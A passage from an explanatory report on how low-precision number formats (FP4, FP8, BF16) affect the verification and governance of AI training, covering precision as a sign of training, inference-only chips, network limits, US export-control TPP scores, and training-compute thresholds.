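| Chance that a job with the sign is training | 21% | 12% |
| Chance that a job without the sign is training | 0.9% | 8.5% |

Before looking at precision, the verifier would put the chance that a job is training at 10%. At first, seeing 16-bit arithmetic raises this to 21%, and not seeing it almost rules out training. Later, seeing it raises the chance only to 12%, and not seeing it lowers the chance only to 8.5%. By then, half of the training jobs don't show 16-bit arithmetic.

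Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would do much better if its error rates held in this data centre. It would flag about 99 of the 100 training jobs and 28 of the 900 inference jobs, so a flagged job would have a 78% chance of being training. If the precision cue were independent of the classifier, also seeing 16-bit arithmetic would raise that chance to 90% in the first case but only to 82% in the second. The two cues would probably overlap, because number formats affect a chip's speed and power, so precision would add less.

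The calculation would change again if the operator were cheating. Suppose hidden training never used 16-bit arithmetic, while inference still used it 40% of the time. A job without 16-bit arithmetic would then have a 16% chance of being training, up from the 10% the verifier started with. The absence of 16-bit arithmetic would therefore make training less likely if the operator were honest but more likely if the operator were cheating, and the verifier is trying to find out which is true.

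### The cost of hiding

A sign is useful against cheating if avoiding it is expensive. Heim and colleagues point out that the more a customer disguises a job, the less efficiently the job runs, which could matter for training runs that cost tens of millions of dollars. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, disguising training reduced its speed by 28% to 69%, so a 100-day job would take 139 to 326 days.

An operator who switches from BF16 to FP8 removes the precision sign and saves money. At the speedups NVIDIA measured on H100 chips, a job that took 100 days in BF16 would take 65 to 77 days in FP8. The switch would add nothing to the cost of cheating, and the verifier could not treat it as suspicious, because even an operator unaware of the verifier would have good reason to make it.

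The saving from FP8 depends on the hardware. On a chip without FP8 units, such as NVIDIA's A100, the operator would have to simulate FP8 in a larger format and would gain no speed. Even where disguising training would raise its cost, that might not deter a government. Scher and Thiergart thought the states they had in mind could afford to spend 20% more on training to disguise how busy their chips were.

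Removing FP32 master weights is still risky, because a failed full-scale run would waste a great deal of computing time. If memory-saving methods that drop them work at that scale, operators will be able to remove this sign of training to save money too.

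## Could chips or rules limit training by limiting precision?

Limiting precision would probably not stop anyone from training a model. A chip that is fast only in FP8 can do most of the arithmetic of a modern training run, and slowing a chip's 16-bit arithmetic enough to hurt training would hurt inference about as much. Existing rules do not limit precision. The score that the US uses to restrict chip exports is about the same for an H100 in FP8 as in FP16, and the compute thresholds that governments set for training runs are based on the number of operations, regardless of format.

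### Inference-only chips

An agreement could require data centres to use chips that run finished models well but are too slow to train new ones. Inspectors would then only have to check which chips a data centre holds. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of such *inference-only chips* as "Medium" and expect them to take one to four years to develop. They name Groq, Amazon's Inferentia and Sohu as examples of chips that already favour inference.

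They warn that favouring inference is not enough, because an operator could probably adapt some of these chips for training without much effort, as someone has already done with Inferentia. Other chips may be unsuitable for training because they run operations in an inflexible order, but a government that wanted to train on them would work hard to get around that.

They treat precision only as something a verifier might observe, and their entry on inference-only chips does not mention it. They come closest to proposing a precision limit when they suggest that secure hardware could allow or forbid particular mathematical operations, which could in principle include all FP32 arithmetic.

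### What a precision limit would slow down

The H100 already has a peak rate of only about 67 trillion operations per second in ordinary FP32, compared with about 1,000 trillion in FP16 or BF16 and 2,000 trillion in FP8. Inflection AI still used 5,000 of these chips to train Inflection-2.

Even if FP32 were slowed much further, the weight update would take little of a training step's time, because it uses only about a millionth of the step's operations. If DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion weights are spread over 2,048 chips, each chip updates about 330 million weights per step, which takes about 5 billion operations. A chip that did only 100 billion FP32 operations per second, 670 times fewer than an H100, would finish in about 0.05 seconds. The rest of the step would take almost 4 seconds even at the H100's peak FP8 speed.

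Slow FP32 would be a bigger problem for long sums. DeepSeek moved a partial sum to FP32 after every 128 products, and adding those partial sums on this hypothetical chip would take about five minutes per step. But inference involves equally long sums, and serving a model in a block-scaled format also requires applying scale factors. A company designing an inference chip would therefore have good reason to build wide accumulators into its matrix units, as NVIDIA did for Blackwell, and training could use them too.

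The 16-bit layers are the largest part of training that a precision limit could slow down. Suppose a chip matched a GB200 in FP4 and FP8 but was 20 times slower in BF16. The table shows the estimated time three jobs would spend on multiplication, if each would take 100 units of time on a GB200 entirely in BF16.

| Job | Share in BF16 | Time on a GB200 | Time on the limited chip | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
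| Training in FP8, with the mix in *Puro-2B* | 28% | 64 | 596 | 9.3 times |
| Training in FP4, with NVIDIA's 2025 method | 16% | 37 | 341 | 9.2 times |
| Serving gpt-oss-120b, with the rest in FP4 | 30% | 47.5 | 617.5 | 13 times |

The limit would slow serving more than training. Developers could redesign their models to use less 16-bit arithmetic, as Ding and colleagues did for attention, but the same changes would also help training.

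A chip that was fast only in FP4 would be a more serious obstacle to training, since Agrusa and colleagues found that some linear layers need higher precision. But DeepSeek trained with its linear layers in FP8, so a limit meant to hinder training would have to slow FP8 too. That would slow the many services that run models in FP8.

Getting around a precision limit would still take extra time or effort. With the extra tokens that FP4 runs needed on AMD chips, a 100-day job would take 108 to 127 days at the same speed. The trainer might also have to write low-level code, as DeepSeek did for the H800. These obstacles might deter a company but probably not a government.

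### Limits on communication and code

Scher and Thiergart think the most promising limit is one on the network. Inspectors would divide a data centre into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. A pod serving a language model only has to send and receive text, while pods training a model together have to exchange gradients for all its weights, usually at every step. Scher and Thiergart rate this limit "High" and think inspectors could set it up in under a year with existing network equipment, cameras and physical inspections, without seeing any code.

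Low precision weakens this limit because gradients take up less space in FP4 than in BF16. Suppose a pod generates a million tokens per second at 4 bytes each, and inspectors allow 100 times that traffic, or 400 megabytes per second. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, one set of gradients is 1,342 gigabytes in BF16, which would need 56 minutes to send, and 377 gigabytes in NVFP4, which would need 16 minutes. Sending the gradients for all of the roughly 235,000 steps in DeepSeek-V3's training would take about 25 years in BF16 and 7 years in NVFP4.

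The limit would therefore still work against ordinary training in FP4. It would be weaker against training methods that exchange gradients less often, and Scher and Thiergart warn that progress in these methods could make it ineffective. The limit might also block permitted services that handle images or video, which need more traffic than text.

Another option is to control which programs a chip may run. An international authority could approve specific code, such as the code for serving one named model on one type of server, and secure hardware would block everything else. Scher and Thiergart describe building this into the chip or into a tamper-proof box around it. The check would block a training program whatever number format it used.

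*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses four types of mechanism, based on a workshop of hardware, machine learning and policy researchers. Chips could report how much computation a training run used, prove which other chips they were connected to, prove where they were, or stop working without a valid licence. None of the four depends on slowing down a number format.

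### The export-control score

The United States restricts exports of AI chips partly by their *total processing performance*, or TPP. The definition is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls:

$$
\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}
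$$

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a total, so the formula counts it as two. The bit length is the width of the wider number being multiplied, so an FP4 weight times an FP8 activation counts as 8 bits. If a chip supports several formats, its score is the highest among them. The score excludes extra speed from skipping zeros.

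The strictest category starts at a TPP of 4,800, or at 1,600 for chips with a high score relative to their area. The rule gives the example that 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both score 4,800. The same calculation for the H100 gives:

| Format | Trillion operations per second | Bit length | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 (ordinary arithmetic) | 67 | 32 | 2,144 |
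| FP16 or BF16 | 1,000 | 16 | 16,000 |
| FP8 | 2,000 | 8 | 16,000 |

If NVIDIA removed all 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic from the H100, its score would still be 16,000. The rule therefore gives chipmakers no reason to limit precision. The newer GB300 scores highest in FP4. It runs FP4 three times as fast as FP8, so its score is 1.5 times as high at 4 bits as at 8.

Because TPP multiplies by bit length, it counts an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one. That is a reasonable measure of the hardware an operation needs, but not of how much training it can do. On a chip that scores exactly 4,800 in BF16, FP8 and FP4, the peak speed of training with NVIDIA's FP4 method would be 2.7 times that of training in BF16. A fixed TPP limit therefore allows more training as developers move to lower precision.

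Other US export measures treat bit length differently. *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (Federal Register, 2006) replaced an older measure that counted operations on short numbers, because the older measure did not separate cheap, widely available computers from specialised high-end ones. The replacement counts only floating-point operations of 64 bits or more, which AI training hardly uses. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023) includes a category with lighter controls for chips that do at least 8 trillion operations per second at any bit length. A chip that does 4 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 8 trillion at 8 bits falls into this category only because of its 8-bit speed.

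In November 2026 the US government applied TPP to whole data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to stop companies based in countries such as China from using advanced US chips abroad to train advanced models. Exporters need a licence to send such chips to a data centre that gives these companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), linked data centres that share work are counted together towards this limit.

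That is the computing power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The estimate implies 16,000 TPP per chip. At peak speed, 750 H100s could do the 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations of DeepSeek-V3's training in about 29 days in FP8, compared with 57 days in BF16. Real runs would take several times as long, because chips rarely run near peak speed. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops, but it sets no separate limits for inference or for any number format.

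### Thresholds that count operations

Rules about models, rather than chips, usually count the operations used in training. As O'Gara and colleagues note, Executive Order 14110, a 2023 US order no longer in force, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its text refers to "integer or floating-point operations" and does not mention their precision. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which it defines as any mathematical operations involving floating-point numbers. An FP4 multiplication therefore counts as much as an FP32 one under both rules. The European definition leaves out integer operations, but this matters little as long as developers pretrain in floating point.

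A US export rule from January 2025 also set a threshold of 10²⁶ "computational operations", according to Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips* (2025). It would have required licences to export the weights of unpublished models trained with more operations than that. The government never enforced it, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the November 2026 rule removed the control on weights.

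Training in FP4 instead of FP16 takes less hardware time but almost the same number of operations, because the model needs the same multiplications for every token. The number may rise slightly if the FP4 run needs more tokens. At peak speed, 11,600 H100s would take about 100 days to do 10²⁶ operations in FP16 and 50 days in FP8. The H100 cannot multiply in FP4, but the same number of FP4-capable chips with the same TPP would take 25 days. With NVIDIA's FP4 method, which keeps some layers in BF16, they would take about 37 days.

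Weighting operations by bit length, as TPP does, would make these thresholds worse. A run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations in FP16 would count four times as much as the same run in FP4, although the two models would probably have similar abilities. A developer could therefore cut a run's official size to a quarter by switching from FP16 to FP4. Counting every operation equally avoids this loophole.

Low-precision training makes the operation count harder to check from outside. If a verifier knows that 11,600 chips ran for 90 days and assumes they used FP16, it would calculate a maximum of 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations, just under the threshold. The same number of chips that can run FP4 at the same TPP could have performed up to 3.6 × 10²⁶ operations in that time. A verifier without reliable information about which format was used would have to assume the fastest one the chips support, which would overstate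 the work of an honest operator using FP16.

Repeated work also makes the count uncertain. To save memory, training software often discards activations and recomputes them in the backward pass. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a declared run of 10²⁵ operations for which the chips did 1.5 × 10²⁵. They warn that an operator might use this gap to hide other computation. FP8 training stores some activations in half the space, so the software may need to recompute less, and the size of the gap could also depend on the number format.
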